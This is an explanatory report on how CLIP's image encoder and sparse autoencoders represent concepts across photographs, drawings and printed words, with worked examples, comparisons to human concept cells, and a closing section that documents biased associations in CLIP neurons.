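# Sparse autoencoder features in CLIP that respond to a concept as text, symbol, drawing or photograph

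## CLIP, its image encoder and sparse autoencoders

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images and introduced in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same for text, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and text belong together. To study the image network, researchers often train another network, called a sparse autoencoder, on its internal activity. The sparse autoencoder expresses each state of the image network as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. A feature's strength on a given input is its activation, and the feature "fires" when its activation is above zero.

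Suppose a feature activates for photographs of dogs, for the cartoon dog on a pet-food logo, and for a white card with the word "dog" printed on it. It stays at zero for photographs of cars, for car makers' logos and for the printed word "car". A feature that responds to one concept in several formats, as this one does, is a cross-format feature. The photograph, the logo and the card share almost no colours, outlines or textures, so it is unclear what the feature responds to. It may respond to the concept of a dog. It may respond to fur and, for unrelated reasons, to the letter shapes d-o-g. Or it may respond to a broader range of printed text, which testing more cards would reveal. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of how CLIP represents an image and how an autoencoder derives a feature.

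### Two encoders and one loss

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP from scratch on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Its text encoder is a transformer, a network that processes a sequence of vectors and uses an operation called attention to mix information between positions. A tokenizer cuts the caption's characters into word fragments, and the encoder's final state at the end-of-text marker represents the whole caption. The image encoder receives only pixels. Radford and colleagues built five versions as convolutional networks and three as vision transformers.

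A learned linear projection carries the output of each encoder into a shared space, where CLIP scales every vector to length one. These vectors are the embeddings, and the dot product of two of them is their cosine similarity. Training works on a batch of $N$ pairs at a time. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $v_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$, and $s_{ij} = \alpha\, u_i \cdot v_j$ for their scaled similarity, where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the model also learns. The contrastive loss is

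$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

Each fraction is a probability in a multiple-choice test. The left-hand one is the probability of matching image $i$ to its own caption out of all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand one is the probability of matching caption $i$ to its own image. Three invented pairs show the arithmetic, with these cosine similarities:

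| | "our dog in the garden" | "a red car" | "tomato soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the dog | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| photo of the car | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| photo of the soup | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

With $\alpha = 10$, the scores for the dog photo are 5, 3 and 1, and its own caption gets probability $e^5/(e^5+e^3+e^1) = 0.87$. The corresponding probabilities are 0.84 for the car photo and 0.94 for the soup photo. Down the columns, the matching photo gets probability 0.94 for the dog caption, 0.67 for the car caption and 0.96 for the soup caption. The average of the six negative logarithms is 0.15, compared with 1.10 for random guessing among three options. Nearly half of the loss comes from the car caption, whose similarity to the dog photo is 0.3. A training step therefore moves the dog photo's embedding away from that caption and the car photo's embedding towards it. Radford and colleagues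 used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The loss contains no term for how an image shows its subject, so training pulls a photograph and a drawing with near-identical captions towards nearly the same point.

The trained model can also classify images without further training. A user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a dog", runs the resulting sentences through the text encoder, and picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding.

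### From pixels to the class token

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence, as a language model does a sentence. The model cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $HW/P^2$ square patches of $P \times P$ pixels. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, or token, and a learned position embedding marks where the patch came from. The sequence also includes a class token that doesn't correspond to any patch. This token starts from the same learned values for every image and gathers information from the patches through attention. In CLIP, the projection of its final state is the embedding of the whole image.

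| CLIP model | Patches in a 224 × 224 image | Layers | Numbers per token | Numbers in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 49 | 12 | 768 | 512 |
| ViT-B/16 | 196 | 12 | 768 | 512 |
| ViT-L/14 | 256 | 24 | 1,024 | 768 |

Every layer updates the tokens in two steps:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell.$$

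MSA is multi-head self-attention, which moves information between tokens. MLP is a small two-layer network that works on each token separately, and LN is layer normalization. MSA and MLP each add their result to the vector already at each position, so that vector is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, write the final output as the sum of what every attention and MLP block contributed. Most sparse autoencoders for CLIP get their data from the residual stream.

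What such an autoencoder describes depends on the layer and the token it is applied to. *VisualScratchpad*, a 2026 paper on the larger ViT-L model, samples six of the 24 layers, including the penultimate one, from which the language model LLaVA-NeXT takes its image input. An autoencoder on the class token gives one description per image, while an autoencoder on patch tokens gives one per patch and can show where in the picture a feature fires. These descriptions can differ, since a feature for a printed word may fire on the patches that hold the letters even if little of that information reaches the class token.

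### Two things called "text"

The literature on CLIP uses "text" for two different inputs. A caption is a string, which the text encoder receives as a sequence of word fragments. The word "dog" printed on a card is part of an image, which the image encoder receives as pixels, with nothing to mark them as letters. Radford and colleagues kept the two apart when they tested whether CLIP could read. They turned sentences from a collection of film reviews into images, gave these to the image encoder, and called them "rendered text". The feature in the opening example belongs to the image encoder and all three of its inputs are images, so a string given to the text encoder does not affect it.

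Photograph, drawing, logo, symbol and rendered text are therefore formats, or ways for an image to show a concept, while image and text string are modalities, or kinds of input. Authors use the word "multimodal" for both. Goh (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, used it for units of CLIP's image encoder that respond to one subject in photographs, sketches and pictured words, and OpenAI used it the same way in announcing the work. All of those inputs are pixels, so the units cross formats within a single modality. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), by contrast, the samples that reveal a unit's concept include both texts and images. A feature that crosses formats may have no matching feature for captions, and one that responds to both images and captions may respond less well to a logo or a printed word than to a photograph.

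### More concepts than neurons

In this report, a neuron is a unit of the original network, and a feature is a unit of the sparse autoencoder. Many papers call the autoencoder's units latents, and some call them neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reserves "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture singles out, such as the units inside an MLP block, where a non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately. The residual stream has no such coordinates. Rotating all its vectors and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything by itself.

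Neurons in MLP blocks are more likely to have a clear meaning, but many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. If the feature in the opening example were polysemantic, responding to dog photographs and an unrelated letter pattern, it would look like a cross-format feature without being one.

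Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. On this hypothesis, a network stores each concept as a direction in its activation space, and it stores more concepts than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The overlap causes interference, because a concept that is present also produces a faint false signal along every direction that overlaps with its own. Interference stays low when concepts are sparse. Most images contain no dog, violin or lighthouse, for example, so the false signals from such concepts seldom add up.

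Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a very small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 produces a false signal of 0.31 in each neighbour and −0.81 in each of the other two. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the negative signals, and a small negative offset can remove the positive ones.

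According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), common and important features tend to get cleaner directions than rare ones. In CLIP, an everyday concept such as "dog" would then be subject to less interference than an obscure brand. Elhage and colleagues stress that it is uncertain how far the results from toy models carry over to large networks.

A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition either. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each requiring a different prediction. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The network therefore does better when the neuron responds to two features, even though there is no superposition.

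### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, it should be possible to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. The sparse autoencoder is the most common tool for this, and it needs no labels: *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on nothing but the activations of a language model. The same recipe works on CLIP's tokens. Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ numbers, and let the dictionary have $n$ features, with $n$ larger than $d$. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder and decoder are

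$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder subtracts a typical activation $b_{\text{pre}}$, takes the dot product of the remainder with one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ per feature, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero. The outcome $z$ is the sparse code, a list of $n$ feature activations that are mostly zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds everything up to give $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimize

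$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The reconstruction term measures how far $\hat{x}$ lies from $x$. The L1 penalty is the sum of the feature activations, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features for every input, and nothing would push individual features to be meaningful on their own. The directions usually have length one. Otherwise, doubling every direction and halving every activation would halve the penalty without changing $\hat{x}$, so training could keep lowering the penalty without making the activations sparser.

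Gao and colleagues favour another way of enforcing sparsity. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest values in the code and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big).$$

The number of active features is then a setting, and the L1 penalty can go.

Recovering $n$ activations from only $d$ numbers is impossible in general, because many different codes fit the same $x$. Sparsity narrows the choice. Finding the sparsest code exactly is computationally intractable, but the autoencoder approximates it in a single pass. Bricken and colleagues consider the autoencoder's weakness as an algorithm an advantage, because a stronger one might find structure in the activations that the network itself cannot use.

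### A small example, there and back

This example uses a three-dimensional space and a dictionary of six features with invented labels, arranged in opposite pairs like those in the experiment of Elhage and colleagues. The input is a photograph of a dog with lettering on its collar, and its activation vector is $x = (2.6,\ 0.4,\ 1.4)$. Subtracting $b_{\text{pre}} = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$ leaves $(2.1,\ -0.1,\ 0.9)$. Each row of the encoder equals the feature's direction, every encoder offset is −0.2, and $\lambda$ is 0.4.

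| Feature | Direction | Dot product | After offset and ReLU | With TopK, $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| car | (−1, 0, 0) | −2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| grass | (0, 1, 0) | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| snow | (0, −1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| letters | (0, 0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| sky | (0, 0, −1) | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

With the ReLU, the code is $z = (1.9, 0, 0, 0, 0.7, 0)$. The decoder returns $\hat{x} = 1.9\,(1,0,0) + 0.7\,(0,0,1) + b_{\text{pre}} = (2.4,\ 0.5,\ 1.2)$. The squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.09$, the penalty is $0.4 \times 2.6 = 1.04$, and the total loss is 1.13. Setting dog to 2.1, snow to 0.1 and letters to 0.9 would reconstruct the input perfectly, but the penalty would be 1.24, so the inaccurate code has the lower loss. Gao and colleagues identify it as a defect of the L1 penalty that it shrinks all activations in this way. The TopK code avoids this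 shrinkage and reconstructs $(2.6,\ 0.5,\ 1.4)$, with a squared error of 0.01.

Both versions remove the faint snow signal, which helps if it was interference but loses information if the picture contained a little snow. If a photograph contained a dog and a car at equal strength, the contributions of this opposite pair would cancel and the code would show neither. Opposite pairs therefore suit only features that seldom occur together.

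### The figures that describe an autoencoder

The *expansion factor* is the number of features divided by the number of dimensions, $n/d$, and equals 2 in the example. The CLIP autoencoders released with *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) have an expansion factor of 64, which turns 768 dimensions into 49,152 features. A larger dictionary has room to represent rarer concepts and to split a common one across several features.

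*L0* is the number of features active for one token, usually averaged over many tokens. In the example it is 2. In a TopK autoencoder, $k$ sets it in advance. L0 for patch tokens can't be compared directly with L0 for the class token, since a ViT-B/32 produces 49 patch codes and one class-token code for the same picture.

*Explained variance* expresses the quality of the reconstruction as a share:

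$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and the sums run over a test set. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on always answering with the mean. If $b_{\text{pre}}$ is that mean, the ReLU code above explains $1 - 0.09/5.23$, or 98 per cent, of this single vector. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, carry the unexplained part along as a separate error term. CLIP may well use information in that remainder, and no feature in the dictionary accounts for it.

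High explained variance is also weak evidence that the features are the network's own. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own feature, but such a dictionary would explain nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), treats recovering true features as separate from reconstruction. It cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4 per cent of them at $k = 20$ but only 23.4 per cent at $k = 50$. The same check can't be run on CLIP because its true features are unknown.

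*Dead features* never fire over a long stretch of data, which Gao and colleagues set at 10 million tokens. They take up space in the dictionary and describe nothing. In their trials on language models, up to 90 per cent of features died without countermeasures. Two remedies worked well: starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, as in the example, and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. A feature that is dead on one collection of images may still fire on another.

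*Top-activating images* are the pictures in a collection for which a feature's activation is highest. Researchers typically look at a small set of them and name the feature after what they have in common, such as "dog". With patch tokens, a feature has many activations per picture, which must be combined into one number to rank the pictures. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) takes the average over all patches, which can push pictures of rendered text down the list. In a ViT-B/16, a word that covers four of the 196 patches at an activation of 5 has an average of 0.10, while a dog that covers half the picture at an activation of 2 has an average of 1. Dog photographs would fill the top of the list even though the feature responds more strongly to the word in each patch it covers. The list also depends on the collection. If the collection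 contains no printed words, researchers cannot tell from the list whether the feature fires for them.

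## Neurons that respond to a concept as a photograph, a drawing or a word

Sixteen years before anyone described such units in CLIP, neuroscientists found cells in the human brain that respond to one person in photographs, drawings and written names. For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted in the medial temporal lobe to locate the source of their seizures. This region includes the hippocampus and is central to memory. One cell in a patient's right hippocampus fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her dressed as Catwoman, for a drawing of her, and for her written name. It did not fire for other drawings or for pictures of Catwoman played by someone else.

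### The 2005 recordings

In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. In later sessions, they saw three to eight variants of each pictured subject that had produced a response. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. The researchers counted a response if the median number of spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared was at least two and more than five standard deviations above the baseline. They recorded 993 units, each either one cell or a small cluster whose signals the electrode could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and a responsive unit reacted on average to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures.

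The researchers measured how well a unit's responses distinguished pictures of one person from all other pictures. They lowered a threshold step by step from the strongest response and, at each step, plotted the share of that person's pictures with responses above it against the share of all other pictures with responses above it. The area under the resulting curve equals the probability that a random picture of the person produces a stronger response than a random picture of anything else, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level. The Halle Berry cell scored 0.99. The researchers then repeated the calculation for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures and accepted a unit only if its real score was higher than all 99. Fifty-one of the 132 units passed, with a median score of 0.94.

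In 18 of the 21 sessions the patients also saw written names. Only eight of the 132 responsive units (6 per cent) fired for pictures of a subject and for its name but for no other name. One unit fired for photographs of the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple and for the words "Sydney Opera", but not for "Eiffel Tower". The patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House, so the unit's responses matched what the patient believed. The two buildings also look somewhat alike, so a response to shape would explain the firing for the photographs just as well, though not the firing for the words.

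### Two conditions

A unit that follows a concept across formats responds to the concept in each format, and it does not respond to other concepts in those same formats. To make this exact, let $a(x)$ be the unit's activation on an image $x$ and choose a threshold $t$. For a concept $c$ and each format $f$, define

$$h_f = P\big(a(x) > t \mid x \text{ shows } c \text{ in format } f\big), \qquad q_f = P\big(a(x) > t \mid x \text{ shows another concept in format } f\big).$$

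The first condition is that $h_f$ is high in every format. The second is that $q_f$ is low in every format.

The comparison has to stay within one format. For example, a unit that fires for any printed word will fire for a card with the word "dog" but not for photographs of cars, so a test that compares the card with the photographs would misidentify the unit as a dog detector. Comparing the card with other cards shows that the unit is not specific to dogs, because $q_f$ for rendered text is then 1.

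A score pooled over formats can also hide a unit's failure to respond to one of them. Suppose a test contains eight photographs of a person and one card with the person's name, and a unit fires for all eight photographs but for nothing else. The area under its ROC curve is $(8 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5)/9 = 0.94$, although the unit does not respond to the name. The 51 units that passed the 2005 test are therefore weaker evidence that a unit can respond to both pictures and words than the eight units that responded to names.

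Neuroscientists now call these cells concept cells, and more recent recordings have found them in larger numbers. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) found 314 units in 17 patients that responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of these (27 per cent) also responded to its written name. The share was 43 per cent in the amygdala and 12 per cent in the parahippocampal cortex. These figures are not directly comparable with the 6 per cent of 2005, because the 2026 study calculated them without the units that responded to several pictures. Each session also included at most twelve names, so there are few comparisons to show that a cell does not respond to other names.

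Some concept cells respond to more than images. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a 2009 report of a cell that fired for pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her name, both written and spoken. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a cell in the amygdala that responded to a picture of a banana, its smell and the written word. Neurons in CLIP's image encoder receive only images, so they can respond to a concept in different visual formats, such as a photograph, a drawing or a written word, but not in other modalities such as sound or smell.

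Limited evidence suggests that CLIP resembles the hippocampus more broadly. Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, compared brain scans of five people looking at 50 images with the internal states of many networks. As a group, networks trained on more than one modality matched the hippocampus better than vision-only or language-only networks, but the difference between CLIP and an ordinary image classifier was not statistically significant.

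### Spider-Man, yellow and a sample of fifty

Goh and colleagues looked for such neurons in four CLIP models, concentrating on RN50x4, a mid-sized convolutional version. They studied the last convolutional layer in three ways. They collected the images that activated a neuron most. They used feature visualization, which generates artificial images by adjusting pixels to maximize the neuron's activation. They also rendered English words as images and ranked them by activation, which gave them examples of text even if few of their photographs contained any.

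Neuron 244 responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings of the character, to spider-themed icons and to the printed word "spider". By comparison, a person-detecting neuron in Inception v1 responds to photographs of faces but not noticeably to drawings of faces or to text.

Whether the Spider-Man neuron meets the second condition depends on which concept it is named after. It also fires for real spiders and for heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films, so it has many false positives as a detector of the character. It works better as a detector of a broader theme that includes both spiders and the comic-book world. Another neuron responds to the colour yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". It also fits a broad concept (yellow things) better than a narrow one (the colour).

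Goh and colleagues also examined 50 neurons from this layer. They judged 38 (76 per cent) interpretable, nine (18 per cent) polysemantic with facets that were each interpretable, and three (6 per cent) uninterpretable. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the interpretable share is 64 to 88 per cent. "Interpretable" was a human judgement and did not require a neuron to respond to several formats. Some neurons in the layer detect an art style, for example, and others detect letter patterns.

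The letter-pattern neurons respond to spelling rather than meaning. One detects the ending "-ing", and its activation falls roughly with the number of letter changes needed to give a word that ending. It generalizes well across font sizes and to rotated text.

Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, found many text-selective neurons and fewer multimodal ones in a convolutional CLIP. They printed eleven colour names in mismatched font colours on backgrounds of a third colour, 495,000 images in all, and sorted the neurons by what the images that activated them most strongly had in common. Some neurons responded to a colour, some to any word, and some to one colour word whatever its font colour. They counted a neuron as multimodal only if it responded to a colour as a word, as a font colour and as a background. Text-selective neurons were especially numerous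 in the deepest layers. Some of the multimodal colour neurons appeared in shallower layers than the cross-format units found in earlier work, which Arias and colleagues attribute to colour being a simple property.

### What a neuron does below its maximum

The images that activate a neuron most strongly show only one end of its range. To cover the whole range, Goh and colleagues divided it into equal intervals, from the most negative activation to the most positive, and sampled the same number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing the activations. This gave an estimate of the probability that an image at a given activation level belongs to a given category.

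"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" describes a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they studied. They labelled about 650 images by hand. Of those that activated the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90 per cent were related to Trump: photographs, caricatures, effigies and campaign hats. Images of political associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it less strongly. Images of musicians, video games, civil rights activists and rainbow flags produced the most negative activations. Only four of the labelled images related to black or gay rights, so the researchers found twenty more through an image search. These consistently produced activations of about −3 to −6 standard deviations. The negative values exist only before the ReLU. Sparse autoencoder features cannot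 be negative either, so an autoencoder would need another feature to represent what produces these negative activations.

Such a plot shows how often a neuron is right when it fires, but not how often it misses. Suppose a collection of a million images contains 200 Trump cartoons and the neuron doesn't respond to half of them. The 100 missed cartoons have activations near zero, as do hundreds of thousands of unrelated pictures. A labeller who sees a few dozen images from that interval will probably see none of the cartoons, and the plot will look just as good as for a neuron that responds to every cartoon. The plot can therefore show a high $q_f$ but gives little evidence of a low $h_f$. To measure misses, researchers must first choose images by concept and then look at the activations. Goh and colleagues did this with photographs of eleven public figures speaking at a microphone, but not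 with drawings or names.

The researchers labelled more than 400 images to study an "East Africa" neuron. The strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names, maps, mobile phone companies and television networks. Medium activations, which are much more common, came mostly from people of African descent. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because a flag is strong evidence of a region but appears in few images, while many images contain faces, which are weak evidence. Looking only at the strongest activations would suggest that the neuron detects national symbols, although most of the time it responds to ethnicity. The regional label is also loose, since the word that activates the neuron most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa.

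### Concept, association, unrelated meanings and shared spelling

A neuron that fires for several things may be responding to one concept in many formats, but there are other possible explanations. The table gives invented activations for five units that all respond to the printed word "Trump".

| Image | One concept | Loose association | Unrelated meanings | Shared spelling | Lexical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
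| photograph of Trump | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| drawing of Trump | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| printed "Trump" | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| photograph of Mike Pence | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| photograph of a lighthouse | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| printed "trumpet" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| photograph of a trumpet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The first three rows cannot separate the four units on the left. Only images of other things can.

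**Association.** The real Trump neuron fits the second column. An Obama neuron likewise fires more weakly for Michelle Obama, and a neuron for the morning fires for breakfast. Human concept cells show the same pattern. The Oprah Winfrey cell fired more weakly for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes a cell that responded to the actor Mr. T and his written name, and also to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone. All three acted in *Rocky* films, so the cell's responses match neither one person nor the whole cast. Arruda and Quian Quiroga attribute the response to Lundgren to an association that the patient had learned.

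Other researchers suspect that cells respond to several faces because the faces look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the study behind this view showed each picture only once and used a low threshold for counting a response. They add that the cells fired about 0.44 seconds after the picture appeared, too late for early visual processing. Pictures of faces alone can hardly show whether resemblance explains the responses, because people who are associated in memory may also look alike. Responses to written names are more informative because a written name doesn't show a face.

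**Unrelated meanings.** Hough, Liu and Ryan, in *clip enrichment circuits*, found a neuron in the smaller CLIP RN50 that responds both to the printed word "you" and to bloody wounds. They traced the combination to the last layer, which adds the neuron's state from an earlier layer to the output of a new convolution. For this neuron, the earlier state detects "you" and the convolution detects wounds. On an image generated to activate the neuron, the earlier state supplied 99.66 per cent of the total.

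Hough, Liu and Ryan conjecture that a Trump neuron could form in the same way, by adding a detector for the name to a detector for the face. If so, the same operation produces both meaningful and arbitrary combinations, and a neuron's wiring alone does not show which kind it responds to. They also found that the operation is uncommon at this depth. About 86 per cent of the neurons got more than nine tenths of their input from the earlier state, so most combinations must already exist before the last layer.

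**Shared spelling.** Some polysemantic neurons in CLIP combine concepts whose names resemble each other. Goh and colleagues call these neurons conjoined and report one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, one for Christmas and "ass", and one for actors and velociraptors. The concepts overlap only as rendered text, but the neuron's responses extend from text to other images of each concept. By contrast, the lexical unit in the table responds to the letters of "trumpet" but not to the instrument.

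Goh and colleagues offer several explanations without choosing among them. The shared neuron may be left over from early in training, when CLIP may have been unable to tell the words apart. CLIP may still have trouble distinguishing them in some cases, such as very large type. Sharing a neuron may also be an efficient way to pack many concepts into few units, in line with the superposition hypothesis. Or the pairs could be coincidences, since any two concepts have many facets that might happen to overlap.

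### Word embeddings made from pictures of words

The layer's neurons together represent a printed word better than any single neuron does. Goh and colleagues rendered words as images, recorded the layer's activations for each and subtracted their average over 10,000 English words. They call the result an image-based word embedding, by analogy with the vectors that language models learn for words.

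The subtraction is essential because, without it, almost any two printed words have similar activation vectors. Suppose each word's vector consists of a shared part of length 7, for black letters on a white background, and a part of length 1 that is specific to the word. If the specific parts of two words are perpendicular to each other and to the shared part, the cosine similarity of the two vectors is still $49/50 = 0.98$. Hough, Liu and Ryan had the same problem when they searched for the neuron that responds most to the word "Trump" and found a general text detector. They solved it by subtracting the activations for the meaningless string "eeeeee".

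After subtraction, a word's nearest neighbours tend to have related meanings, but spelling and language also affect which words are nearest. The neighbours of "France" include "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis", "Pairs", "Les" and "Des". In a set of embeddings learned from text alone, the neighbours of "France" are "Austria", "Belgium", "Germany" and other countries. The analogy "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals "queen" sometimes works for printed words in CLIP, if one first removes lexical neurons such as the "-ing" detector.

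Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) separated meaning from spelling more carefully in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*. They printed 1,481 words and names on 96 photographic backgrounds. From each image's embedding they subtracted the embedding of a control with a scrambled patch in place of the letters, then averaged over backgrounds and centred the results. In a CLIP vision transformer, the capital was among a country's ten nearest neighbours in 55 per cent of 60 pairs, compared with 2 per cent in an untrained network. The embeddings therefore reflect meaning, but spelling influences them more. CLIP placed a word's synonym among its ten nearest neighbours in 20 per cent of 150 cases, but a word that differed by a single letter in 85 per cent. The three nearest neighbours of "porsche" were "porch", "perch" and "epoch".

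The effect also occurs outside CLIP. The largest DINOv3 model, which was trained on images without captions, scored 60 per cent on capitals and 10 per cent on synonyms.

### Whether words and pictures share a representation

*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) reports that CLIP's image encoder, without the text encoder, can match a picture of a word such as "playground" with a photograph of what the word names. It does this far better than chance, though less accurately than CLIP matches photographs with captions. This suggests that the encoder's representations of words and pictures have something in common, which word embeddings can't show because they compare printed words only with one another. The encoder can also retrieve images of nonsense strings, so it reads letters even when they have no meaning.

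Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, reach the opposite conclusion, that CLIP's image encoder represents a written word and a pictured object separately. They placed 150 category words on 274 photographs and recorded when the word changed CLIP's classification, the same effect that lets the label "iPod" or a row of dollar signs mislead the model. When people name pictures with words printed on them, how much the word interferes depends on how close it is in meaning to the picture, but the words that changed CLIP's classification were no closer in meaning to the original label than the words that didn't.

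The classification data do not justify that inference. With a broad category word on the picture and broad categories to choose from, CLIP changed its answer in 93 per cent of cases. When the word changes the answer this often, closeness in meaning can make little difference. The test also measures the final classification, to which every neuron contributes, so it would not detect a minority of shared neurons among many lexical ones. The two studies are compatible if CLIP represents a printed word and a photograph of the same thing mostly differently, but with a shared component large enough for matching.

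### Languages and scripts

CLIP's training captions were mostly English, yet one "positivity" neuron responds to images of the words "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and to the Indonesian "Selamat". All of these use the Latin alphabet, and Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP mapped a word in another script to its meaning. Arabic, Chinese and Japanese writing activates the neurons for the corresponding regions, so the model recognizes the script without reading the word. A neuron that responds to "dog" in photographs, drawings and English print will therefore probably not respond to the word on a Chinese sign. To explain why CLIP learned to read other European languages but not other scripts, Goh and colleagues suggest that more European-language text may have passed the English filter, or that a model that has already learned an alphabet may need few examples to learn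 another language written in it.

### Harmful associations

The loose associations in these neurons also include prejudices. One neuron responds to images of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror" and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". In the image-based embeddings, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" have a cosine similarity of 0.52, the highest Goh and colleagues saw between "Terrorist" and any word that does not contain "terror". OpenAI reported a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

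A neuron of this kind does harm only if the model relies on it, and there is evidence that CLIP's classifications rely on such neurons. Goh and colleagues trained a simple classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet categories that used only three neurons per category on average. The right category was among its top five predictions 56.4 per cent of the time. They also worked out which image neurons contribute to sentences such as "I am feeling jealous". Jealousy drew on neurons for success and grumpiness, and boredom on neurons for relaxation and grumpiness. To check these results, they raised the main neuron's activation on a blank image and found that the score for the emotion word rose. The same method showed that "accepted" draws on an LGBT neuron, "confident" on one for overweight people and "pressured" on one for Asian culture.

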